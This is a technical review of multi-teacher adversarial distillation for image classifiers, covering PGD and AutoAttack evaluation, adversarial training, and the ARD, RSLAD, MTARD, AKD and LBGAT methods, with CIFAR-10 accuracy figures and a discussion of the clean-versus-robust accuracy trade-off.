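# Multi-teacher distillation to balance clean and robust accuracy

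## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and distillation

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each possible class. Anyone with access to the network's weights can compute how those probabilities change with each pixel, and can usually find a change to the picture, too small for a viewer to notice, that makes the network misclassify it. Training can make a classifier resist such changes, but the resistant classifier normally makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Multi-teacher distillation is meant to recover some of the lost accuracy by training a network, the student, to imitate two already trained networks at once. The clean teacher was trained normally and is accurate on unaltered pictures, while the robust teacher was trained against attacks.

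Researchers judge the student by its clean accuracy and its robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when a specified attack can alter each input within a fixed limit. Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes.

### Adversarial examples and attacks

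Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define the altered input precisely. Take an input $x$ that the classifier correctly assigns to class $c$. A second input $z$ is an adversarial example if it is a valid image, the classifier's top class for it is something other than $c$, and it lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. The usual distance is L-infinity, the largest change to any single number in the image, and the usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255:

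$$\|z-x\|_\infty=\max_i|z_i-x_i|\le \tfrac{8}{255}$$

Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. With a limit of 8/255, the attacker may change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, each by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. This set of permitted changes is called the threat model. Robust accuracy at 8/255 does not measure how well a model classifies rotated images or images with larger changes.

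To attack a network is to search the permitted set for the input with the highest loss. The standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of both attack and defence. PGD starts near $x$, computes how the loss $L$ changes with each input value, moves every value by a small step $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the result back inside the limit ($\Pi$ stands for that last operation):

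$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big)$$

Attacks with more steps are usually stronger. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained had 56.1% accuracy against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty, so a robust accuracy figure means little unless the attack is named.

Even a long PGD run can overestimate a network's robustness. Croce and Hein traced this to PGD's fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network puts almost all its probability on the correct class, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The network then looks robust only because its logits, the raw scores it turns into probabilities, are large.

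AutoAttack runs four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An input counts as correct only if all four attacks fail on it. On 49 published models, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in every case but one, and in 13 cases the gap was more than 10 points. The robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 model by Wang and Zhang fell from 66.9% to 26.93%, while that of a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, fell only from 56.43% to 53.08%. AutoAttack has since become the standard test, but its result is still an upper bound on true robust accuracy, since a better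 attack could lower it.

### Adversarial training and its price

The most effective known defence puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote this adversarial training as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $y$ is the correct label, $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The inner problem is to find the perturbation that raises the current network's loss most. The outer problem is to adjust the weights to lower the loss on that perturbed input. Each training step runs PGD on a batch of images (seven PGD steps in their CIFAR-10 work), then updates the weights as if the perturbed images were the training data. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation,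 justifies treating the perturbation as fixed during the update. The theorem assumes a smoother function than a real network and an exact inner maximum, so the case for the procedure also rests on the observation that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

The network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with normal training but only 87.3% with adversarial training. The gap persists in later models. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the 98 CIFAR-10 models on the public leaderboard RobustBench at the 8/255 limit with normally trained networks. The robust models average 87.49% clean and 53.44% AutoAttack accuracy, and their clean accuracy is about 7.6 points below that of normal networks with the same or a closely related architecture. More than half of the matches use a related architecture, but the exact matches alone give a similar gap of 7.9 points. *Sparse Fine-Tuning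 for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy as hard to handle, while *Robust Alignment* (2026) points to theoretical work that doubts whether it is inherent.

### Distillation

Distillation began as a way to compress networks. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to transfer the abilities of a very large network, or of many networks averaged together, to one small enough to deploy. Ordinary training uses hard labels, which give the correct class probability 1 and every other class 0. A soft label is a trained network's full distribution over classes, used as a training target, and it holds more information than a hard label. In Hinton et al.'s example, a good network shown a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than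 it gives "carrot".

The small probabilities are often too small to affect training, so Hinton and colleagues divided the logits $z_k$ by a temperature $\tau$ before turning them into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(z_k/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

If the logits for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0, the probabilities at temperature 1 are 99.75%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At temperature 4 they are 76.6%, 17.1% and 6.3%. The ranking stays the same, but at temperature 4 the wrong classes have large enough probabilities for a student to learn that garbage truck is a more reasonable mistake than carrot.

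The student then learns to reduce its mismatch with the teacher. The usual measure is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. For student probabilities $S_k$ and teacher probabilities $T_k$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(S,T)=\sum_k T_k\log\frac{T_k}{S_k}$$

The common training objective mixes this with ordinary cross-entropy (CE) on the hard label, where $\alpha$ sets the balance:

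$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(S(x),y)+\alpha\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}(S^\tau(x),T^\tau(x))$$

The factor $\tau^2$ offsets the gradient from the soft labels, which shrinks roughly as $1/\tau^2$. Without it, every change of temperature would change the balance between the two terms. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller one made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels at temperature 20.

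### ARD and RSLAD, the first single-teacher methods

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, tested whether robustness passes from teacher to student in the same way and found that it only sometimes does. A normally trained ResNet-18 with 94.75% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD produced a student with 94.92% and 0%. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 76.54% and 44.46% produced a student with 76.13% and 40.13%, even though that student was trained only on unaltered images. But a much larger robust teacher, a WideResNet-34-10 with 56.61% robust accuracy, produced a small MobileNetV2 student with only 21.69%.

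Their method, ARD, therefore adds adversarial training to distillation. PGD first finds a perturbed input $x'$ that raises the student's cross-entropy loss. The student then minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(S^\tau(x),y)+\alpha\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}(S^\tau(x'),T^\tau(x))$$

The loss pairs the clean input with a hard label and the adversarial input with the teacher's soft label. The teacher sees only the clean image, and the student has to give the same output on the perturbed one. With the same large teacher, the MobileNetV2 student reached 82.63% clean and 50.42% robust accuracy, against 80.50% and 46.90% for adversarial training without a teacher. Those figures use the default $\alpha=1$, which removes the hard-label term.

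Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, noticed that TRADES already resembles distillation. It trains on $\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(f(x'),f(x))$, so the network's own answer on the clean input serves as the soft label for the perturbed one. They concluded that soft labels from a robust model were the useful ingredient, and their method, RSLAD, uses such labels everywhere:

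$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x),T(x))+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x'),T(x)),\qquad x'=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}(S(x'),T(x))$$

RSLAD uses no hard labels, even in the search for $x'$, and keeps the temperature at 1. With a ResNet-18 student and 300 epochs of training for both methods, ARD reached 84.40% clean and 49.70% AutoAttack accuracy, and RSLAD reached 83.38% and 51.49%. RSLAD was therefore 1.8 points more robust than ARD, with clean accuracy one point lower. It remains a common reference point. For example, *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) uses it as the baseline for its main analyses.

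### Why one teacher falls short

Most CIFAR-10 experiments on two-teacher training use the same pair of teachers. The figures below come from *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (Zhao, Wang and Wei, 2023). Its ARD and RSLAD results differ a little from those of Zi and colleagues, who used a different rule to choose which saved version of each student to report.

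| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 (robust teacher) | TRADES | 84.91% | 53.08% |
| ResNet-56 (clean teacher) | normal | 93.18% | 0% |
| ResNet-18 | normal | 94.57% | 0% |
| ResNet-18 | adversarial, no teacher | 84.20% | 43.49% |
| ResNet-18 | ARD, robust teacher | 84.11% | 48.20% |
| ResNet-18 | RSLAD, robust teacher | 83.99% | 50.98% |

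The RSLAD student comes within about two points of its teacher's robust accuracy and within one point of its clean accuracy. However, its clean accuracy is still more than ten points below what the same architecture reaches with normal training. In *Enhanced Accuracy and Robustness via Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues introduced the two-teacher method used in this line of work. They attribute this gap to the use of a single teacher, arguing that the student fits that teacher's distribution, including its weakness on clean images, and they do not think hard labels correct this well enough. They therefore propose using a clean teacher to label clean inputs and a robust teacher to label adversarial inputs.

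Inheritance seems to be only part of the explanation, though. The ResNet-18 adversarially trained without a teacher also reached about 84% clean accuracy. When Zi and colleagues ran RSLAD with soft labels from a normally trained network instead of the robust one, clean accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, to 85.02%, while AutoAttack accuracy dropped by 8.6 points, to 42.87%. Training on adversarial inputs appears to limit clean accuracy regardless of where the labels come from. But that experiment also used the normal network's labels on the adversarial inputs, so it doesn't show what happens when a clean teacher labels only the clean ones.

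A student can also exceed its teacher's accuracy. Goldblum and colleagues used ARD to distil their adversarially trained ResNet-18 into another ResNet-18, and the student reached 79.49% clean and 51.21% robust accuracy, against the teacher's 76.54% and 44.46%. That teacher was weak, which left room for improvement. The robust teacher in the table is a much larger network than its students, and none of the three methods in the table that train on adversarial inputs produces a ResNet-18 that beats it on either measure.

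### The accuracy–robustness frontier

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both clean and robust accuracy and better on one of them. The accuracy–robustness frontier is the set of clean and robust accuracy pairs where neither can be improved without lowering the other, for a given architecture, dataset and budget. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison, a WideResNet-94-16, reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% AutoAttack accuracy and so dominates the ARD and RSLAD students in the table above, but because it is so large, this is not evidence for or against distillation. Extra unlabelled data can also push the "trade-off frontier outward", according to *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*.

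Models A, B, C and D are hypothetical and share the same architecture, data and budget. A and B come from an existing method at two settings, and C and D each come from a different new method.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 51% |
| B | 88% | 47% |
| C | 86% | 49% |
| D | 88% | 50% |

C is more accurate than A and more robust than B, so neither dominates it, but it dominates neither of them. It sits exactly halfway between the two, and some intermediate setting of the existing method would probably have landed in the same place. D is different. It matches B on clean accuracy and adds three points of robustness, so it dominates B, and it dominates C as well. It does not dominate A, which is still the most robust of the four. Once D exists, the frontier consists of A and D. Someone who compared C with A alone could truthfully report two more points of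 clean accuracy without having improved on the old method. (The average of the two measures, known as weighted robust accuracy, is 67.5% for A, B and C alike.)

Real single-teacher methods have settings of this kind. When Goldblum and colleagues trained the MobileNetV2 student with fewer PGD steps in the inner search, its clean accuracy rose from 82.63% at ten steps to 83.38% at six and 84.28% at four, while its robust accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 50.42% to 48.35% and then 46.49%. Going back to ten steps and giving the hard labels a 5% weight produced 84.70% clean accuracy and 46.28% robust accuracy. All four students had one teacher, and none is better than another on both measures. Across them, a gain of roughly two points in clean accuracy came with a loss of four points in robust accuracy.

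Higher clean accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that a second teacher helps, especially if robust accuracy is lower than with a single teacher. The second teacher helps if it produces models like D, which one teacher or none could not match with the same network, data and budget, rather than models like C, which an older method would have reached with a different setting.

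## The training objective with two teachers

Zhao and colleagues presented their two-teacher method, Multi-Teacher Adversarial Robustness Distillation (MTARD), at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2022. In MTARD, the clean teacher labels only clean inputs and the robust teacher labels only adversarial inputs.

### One training step of MTARD

Both teachers finish training beforehand and stay fixed, so only the student's weights change. Each step starts with a batch of 128 images and their correct labels.

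1. PGD searches around each image $x$ for the perturbed input $x'$ that most increases the student's cross-entropy loss on the correct label $y$. The teachers play no part in this search.
2. The clean image $x$ goes through the clean teacher $T_c$, and the adversarial input $x'$ goes through the robust teacher $T_r$. Each teacher returns a soft label.
3. The student classifies both $x$ and $x'$. One KL divergence measures its mismatch with the clean teacher on $x$, and another measures its mismatch with the robust teacher on $x'$.
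4. The weighted sum of the two divergences is the loss, and one step of gradient descent changes the student's weights to lower it.

As a formula:

$$\min_{\theta_S}\ (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x),T_c(x)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x'),T_r(x')\big),\qquad x'=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{CE}\big(S(x'),y\big)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the robust teacher. The full method replaces it with weights that change during training. The correct label is used only in the attack, so if a teacher mislabels a training image, nothing in the loss corrects the mistake.

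The attack in step 1 is PGD-10, which takes ten steps of size 2/255 from a small random offset and stays within the usual limit of 8/255. The steps total 20/255, enough for PGD to cross the whole permitted range and still change direction. Training lasts 300 epochs, or passes through the training set, with momentum 0.9 and weight decay 0.0002. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls by a factor of ten at epochs 215, 260 and 285. On CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, this takes about 117,000 updates. Each update needs ten forward and backward passes through the student for the attack alone. The clean teacher adds only one forward pass through a ResNet-56, so once trained, it adds little computation.

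MTARD also gives the robust teacher the perturbed image, whereas ARD and RSLAD give it only the clean one. It isn't clear that this helps. Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022), in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, distilled a robust ResNet-18 into another ResNet-18 both ways. Their own method, AKD, which queries the teacher on the adversarial input, reached 82.70% clean and 47.66% AutoAttack accuracy, while RSLAD, which queries it on the clean input, reached 82.60% and 47.31%. Some evidence from certified training, which aims at provably robust networks, favors clean inputs. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) found that, at a perturbation limit of 2/255, a robust teacher's internal features on clean inputs were more useful to the student than its features on adversarial inputs.

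### What can go wrong when the teachers share an input

A simpler way to combine two teachers is to average their outputs on every input. Suppose there are three classes, and class 1 is correct for some adversarial input $x'$. The perturbation fools the clean teacher, which gives class 2 a probability of 97%. The robust teacher still ranks class 1 highest, but gives it a probability of only 55%.

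| Possible training target at $x'$ | Class 1 (correct) | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean teacher | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Robust teacher | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Equal blend of the probabilities | 0.285 | 0.635 | 0.08 |
| Equal blend of the logits | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Equal blend of the probabilities, mixed half and half with the correct label | 0.6425 | 0.3175 | 0.04 |

Blending the probabilities equally gives class 2 more than twice the probability of class 1. The robust teacher correctly favours class 1, but the clean teacher is more confident in its wrong answer. Class 1 has the highest probability only if the robust teacher gets more than 79% of the weight. Blending logits raises that threshold to over 86%, because it amounts to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling the result, which favours the more confident teacher even more.

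At temperature 1, the loss pushes each of the student's logits by an amount proportional to the target probability minus the student's own. Suppose the student classifies this input correctly, with probabilities (0.50, 0.35, 0.15). The robust teacher's label pushes class 1 up by 0.05 and class 2 down by 0.05. The blended label pushes class 1 down by 0.215 and class 2 up by 0.285, so it trains the student to make the mistake the attack was meant to cause.

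Giving each teacher its own loss does not help if both losses apply to the same input. Cross-entropy, $-\sum_k T_k\log S_k$, is linear in the target $T$, so two equally weighted losses have the same gradient as one loss on the blended label. The same holds for KL divergence, which differs from cross-entropy only by a term that does not depend on the student. MTARD avoids the problem by applying each loss to a different input, so the clean teacher never labels $x'$.

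Routing does not guarantee a correct label, though. According to *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* (2021), a robust teacher also makes mistakes on inputs close to clean ones, and its guidance becomes less reliable as distillation goes on. The paper proposes relying more on the student's own predictions as the student becomes more robust.

The example also assumes that the perturbation fools the clean teacher. The clean teacher has 0% accuracy against attacks aimed at it, but distillation uses attacks aimed at the student, and some of these may not change the clean teacher's answer. The harm from blending therefore has to be measured, and results from two methods that blend give some idea of its size.

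### Blending in practice: AKD and LMTN

Maroto and colleagues were less interested in compressing networks than in improving a student of the same size as its teacher. Their AKD (Adversarial Knowledge Distillation) trains on the adversarial input alone. With several teachers $T_i$, the loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}\Big(S(x'),\ \alpha\sum_i\beta_i T_i(x')+(1-\alpha)\,y\Big)$$

Here the $\beta_i$ are the teachers' weights, which sum to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how much the teachers count relative to the correct label $y$. Unlike MTARD, AKD has no loss on the clean input, and every teacher labels the adversarial input.

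The loss includes the correct label to compensate for the teachers' mistakes. In the three-class example, with the two teachers weighted equally, any $\alpha$ below 0.74 makes class 1 the most probable class in the target again. The last row of the table shows the target for $\alpha=0.5$. The teachers' soft outputs penalise overconfidence in the student, which Maroto and colleagues expect to help robustness. In their experiments, the correct label was especially useful with a normally trained teacher, since it limited how much of that teacher's vulnerability passed to the student. With a robust teacher, a small weight on the correct label worked best. A WideResNet-28 student trained only on its robust teacher's labels reached 88.09% clean and 60.55% AutoAttack accuracy. Putting 20% of the weight on the correct label raised these to 88.40% and 61.23%. So part of the benefit came from the hard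 labels, which RSLAD and MTARD leave out of the loss.

Maroto and colleagues also mixed two normally trained teachers with two robust ones and varied the robust pair's share. The student's clean and robust accuracy changed smoothly with the share. Adjusting the share is therefore a convenient way to choose a trade-off, but accuracy would also change smoothly if the mixture only moved the student along an existing frontier.

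LMTN comes from ordinary multi-teacher distillation. *Learning from multiple teacher networks* (2017) describes the original method, which averages the teachers' softened outputs and also uses their intermediate layers. Zhao and colleagues adapted it to adversarial training as a comparison for B-MTARD, their 2023 extension of MTARD, which adjusts the teachers' temperatures as well as the loss weights. Their version of LMTN guides the student with a weighted average of both teachers' logits on both clean and adversarial inputs. With the same two teachers and a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10, LMTN had a weighted robust accuracy of 67.09% under AutoAttack, compared with 67.82% for B-MTARD.

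The 0.73-point gap is small, and it does not isolate the effect of routing, because B-MTARD has both balancing mechanisms and LMTN has neither. Plain MTARD, which routes inputs and adapts the loss weights but not the temperatures, scored 66.77%, slightly below LMTN. The PGD results are no clearer. Subtracting the gain that Zhao and colleagues report for the adaptive weights leaves routing with fixed equal weights at about 68.2% and 69.9% under two versions of 20-step PGD, compared with 68.5% and 69.6% for LMTN.

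Routing alone therefore shows no clear advantage over blending here. This may be because the clean teacher is often right on the student's adversarial inputs, so blended labels are rarely as bad as the one in the table. However, Zhao and colleagues report only the average of clean and robust accuracy for LMTN, and the two methods could have reached similar averages with quite different clean and robust accuracies.

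### Why the two losses still conflict

Even with the right teacher on each input, MTARD trains one set of weights on two losses that can conflict. In RSLAD both losses have the same target, the robust teacher's output on the clean image, so a student that gives the same output on $x$ and $x'$ can in principle satisfy both. In MTARD the targets differ. Suppose the clean teacher gives (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) on the clean version of the image in the example, while the robust teacher still gives (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) on the adversarial version. To match both, the student has to lower its probability for class 1 from 0.98 to 0.55, although no pixel value has changed by more than 8/255. If the losses have equal weight, a student that gives the same output on both images can at best output the average of the two targets, (0.765, 0.155, 0.08), which matches neither teacher.

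Zhao and colleagues describe the two teachers as pushing the student in opposite directions, whereas in ordinary multi-teacher distillation all the teachers push towards clean accuracy. In their first paper, they found that giving the two teachers fixed equal weights performed poorly, so they introduced the adaptive weights. Other methods address the same conflict. *CIARD* (2025), for example, tries to resolve it by controlling how far the student's output on adversarial inputs lies from the clean teacher's features.

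The conflict does not depend on having teachers. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, measured it in adversarial training with hard labels. They took the gradient of the clean loss, $g_c$, and that of the adversarial loss, $g_a$, with respect to the network's weights, and combined them into one number:

$$\mu=\|g_c\|_2\,\|g_a\|_2\,\big(1-\cos(g_c,g_a)\big)$$

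This number is large when both gradients are large and point in different directions. Xue and colleagues proved an upper bound on $\mu$ that grows with the square of the perturbation limit. An upper bound does not show that a conflict occurs, so they also trained a logistic regression model to tell two handwritten digits apart. The worst perturbation for this model has an exact formula. As the limit rose from 0.05 to 0.3, $\mu$ grew almost quadratically, and both clean and adversarial accuracy fell. The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence of a conflict, because a larger limit makes the task harder anyway. They also observed the conflict in ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

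*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) measured gradient conflict in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a simple loss that penalises differences between its responses to clean and adversarial inputs. About half of the network's parameters showed a conflict, whatever the batch size. Two unrelated gradients would conflict in roughly the same proportion of parameters, so the result suggests more strongly that the objectives don't help each other than that they directly oppose each other.

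*ExGrad* (2026) varied the weight on the clean gradient. Accuracy under 20-step PGD rose as the weight fell from 0.1 to −0.2, even below zero, where training subtracts the clean gradient from the update. The paper interprets this as a shift along the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, and it warns against concluding that fitting clean data is harmful in general.

Part of the difficulty may come from batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal features using their mean and variance. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) shows that clean and adversarial inputs have different feature statistics, so a single set of estimates fits them badly. Using separate normalisation layers for the two kinds of input avoids this during training. But at test time, nobody knows whether an attacker has altered an image, and the clean layers give good clean accuracy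 but less robustness, while the adversarial layers do the reverse.

The student's size also matters. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi et al., 2026) adds a clean teacher to IBD, a method that transfers a robust teacher's labels and internal features. It uses the same routing as MTARD and weights the clean teacher's loss at 0.1 and the robust teacher's at 0.9. Clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 rose from 83.25% to 84.08%, while AutoAttack accuracy barely changed, from 51.81% to 51.69%. With smaller students, however, the two-teacher versions lost robustness faster than IBD, and the methods were similarly robust only when the student had at least about a quarter of the teacher's parameters. Takahashi and colleagues attribute this to larger students being able to absorb more information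 from two very different teachers.

### LBGAT: a clean model without a robust teacher

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, used a clean model without any robust teacher. The clean model $N$ sees the clean image, the student sees the adversarial version of the same image, and the loss is the mean squared error (MSE) between their logits:

$$\mathrm{MSE}\big(S(x'),N(x)\big)$$

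The perturbation cannot corrupt the target, because $N$ never receives the perturbed image. The student becomes robust because it has to reproduce, on the perturbed image, the clean model's output on the unperturbed image.

In the first version, BGAT, Cui and colleagues trained $N$ beforehand and kept it fixed. In LBGAT (Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training) they trained both networks together, with a cross-entropy term that keeps $N$ accurate on clean images:

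$$\min_{\theta_S,\theta_N}\ \mathrm{MSE}\big(S(x'),N(x)\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(N(x),y\big),\qquad\beta=1$$

Each training step creates adversarial inputs with ten steps of PGD, computes the student's logits on those inputs and the clean model's logits on the clean images, and then updates both networks. The MSE term changes the clean model too, moving it towards logits that the student can match under attack. The clean model can be small: Cui and colleagues used a ResNet-18 to guide a much larger WideResNet-34-10, the reverse of the usual arrangement in distillation.

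Both versions beat ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training reached 86.82% clean accuracy and 52.87% accuracy under 20-step PGD. The fixed version reached 89.00% and 55.40%, and the jointly trained version reached 87.08% and 56.60%. Letting the clean model adapt seems to trade some clean accuracy for robustness, but the comparison is not exact because the fixed clean model was an ensemble of two large networks.

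The AutoAttack results below are for WideResNet-34-10 students trained for 100 epochs, with a perturbation limit of 0.031, slightly under 8/255. $\lambda$ is the weight of the KL term in TRADES, so setting it to zero removes that term from the loss.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, $\lambda=1$ | 88.64% | 48.11% | 62.37% | 22.24% |
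| TRADES, $\lambda=6$ | 84.92% | 52.64% | 56.50% | 26.87% |
| LBGAT with TRADES, $\lambda=0$ | 88.22% | 52.86% | 70.03% | 27.05% |
| LBGAT with TRADES, $\lambda=6$ | 81.98% | 53.14% | 60.43% | 29.34% |

With $\lambda=0$, LBGAT has higher clean and robust accuracy than the more robust TRADES model on both datasets. On CIFAR-100 it is 13.5 points more accurate on clean images and slightly more robust, and it also beats the other TRADES model on both measures. On CIFAR-10 it has 0.4 points less clean accuracy than TRADES with $\lambda=1$, but 4.75 points more robust accuracy. These gains are too large to come from choosing a different trade-off between the two TRADES models, although LBGAT also required training a second network. Adding the TRADES term back at full strength gave a less impressive result on CIFAR-10, where LBGAT was half a point more robust than TRADES but almost three points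 less accurate on clean images.

Cui and colleagues argue that the student keeps its clean accuracy because PGD searches for the worst input near each image, and a student that classifies that input correctly should also classify the clean image correctly. But the same reasoning applies to ordinary adversarial training, which also trains on perturbed inputs and loses a good deal of clean accuracy. The benefit more likely comes from using a clean model's logits as the target. These logits contain information about which classes resemble each other, and Cui and colleagues suggest that this steers the student away from mistakes such as confidently calling a dog a truck.

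The loss used to match the student to its target also affects accuracy. On CIFAR-10, LBGAT with $\lambda=0$ and an MSE loss reached 88.22% clean accuracy and 57.55% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. Replacing the MSE with a KL divergence lowered these to 88.00% and 56.10%. Adding a cross-entropy loss on the student raised clean accuracy to 88.35% but cut robust accuracy to 55.50%. MSE compares the logits themselves, whereas a KL divergence at temperature 1 compares only the resulting probabilities, which stay the same if every logit rises by the same amount. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, showed that KL distillation comes closer to matching logits as the temperature rises and closer to matching labels as it approaches zero. They found that matching logits generally worked better, though they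 studied ordinary distillation.

A routed clean teacher, such as MTARD's, and LBGAT's clean model both receive only clean images, but they supervise different outputs of the student. MTARD's clean teacher provides the target for the student's output on the clean image, and a second teacher supplies the robustness. LBGAT's clean model provides the target for the student's output on the adversarial image, so the same logits have to provide both clean accuracy and robustness. This is close to RSLAD with a normally trained network in place of the robust teacher, a setup that did badly when Zi and colleagues tried it. LBGAT did better, and joint training can't be the whole reason, because a version with a fixed clean model also improved on adversarial training, at least under PGD. Cui and colleagues also used a much larger student than Zi and colleagues' ResNet-18, and matched logits instead of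 probabilities.

LBGAT also uses a separate network to classify clean images. With $\lambda=0$, the student has no loss on clean inputs, so it isn't trained on two competing losses as MTARD's student is. When Cui and colleagues made the clean model and the student share convolution weights, with only their batch normalisation layers separate, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 70.03% to 64.89% and AutoAttack accuracy from 27.05% to 24.02%.

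## Choosing the clean and the robust teacher

Because the teachers never change during training, a poor choice affects every update to the student. On CIFAR-10, pairing the most accurate clean teacher with the most robust teacher available made students worse.

### Stronger teachers in B-MTARD

Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 student with B-MTARD under three pairs of teachers. The first was their usual pair, the ResNet-56 and the TRADES-trained WideResNet-34-10. They then replaced the ResNet-56 with a normally trained WideResNet-34-10, whose clean accuracy of 95.83% is 2.65 points higher. Finally, they replaced the robust teacher with a larger and more robust WideResNet-70-16. The table gives the students' weighted robust accuracy under two versions of 20-step PGD and under the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which tries to raise a wrong class's logit above the correct one.

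| Clean teacher | Robust teacher | PGD, step 2/255 | PGD, step 0.003 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | WideResNet-34-10 | 69.94% | 71.30% | 69.04% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | WideResNet-34-10 | 69.09% | 70.66% | 68.48% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | 68.49% | 70.01% | 67.89% |

Each stronger teacher lowered the student's weighted accuracy by 0.56 to 0.85 points. These differences are small, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how much results vary between repeated runs. The three attacks all test the same three students, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The experiment also never pairs the ResNet-56 with the larger robust teacher, and weighted accuracy doesn't show whether the students lost clean accuracy, robust accuracy or both. The experiment is still fairly good evidence that stronger teachers don't automatically help.

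The clean teacher's accuracy probably isn't what holds the B-MTARD student back. The student reaches 88.20% clean accuracy, five points below the ResNet-56 teacher, but a ResNet-18 trained normally reaches 94.57%, which is more than the teacher. The ResNet-56 also gives nearly hard labels. A label's entropy, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, is zero when one class has all the probability and 2.30 when ten classes share it equally. Based on Zhao and colleagues' measurements, the ResNet-56's labels on clean training images have an average entropy of only about 0.05. A more accurate teacher may also give the student nearly hard labels.

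### Why a very robust teacher can fail

The choice of robust teacher matters more than the choice of clean teacher. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* compared 15 public robust models as teachers for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using one teacher at a time and six distillation methods, including ARD, RSLAD and AKD. The table shows seven of the teachers. Without a teacher, a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES reached 46.46% AutoAttack accuracy.

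| Robust teacher | Parameters | Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy | Transferable share | Students' average AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 73.71% | 19.9% | 43.17% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 67.73% | 54.0% | 48.10% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 64.20% | 67.7% | 50.20% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 63.38% | 14.9% | 42.05% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 59.53% | 64.5% | 48.50% |
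| WideResNet-34-10 | 46 million | 56.94% | 98.1% | 51.87% |
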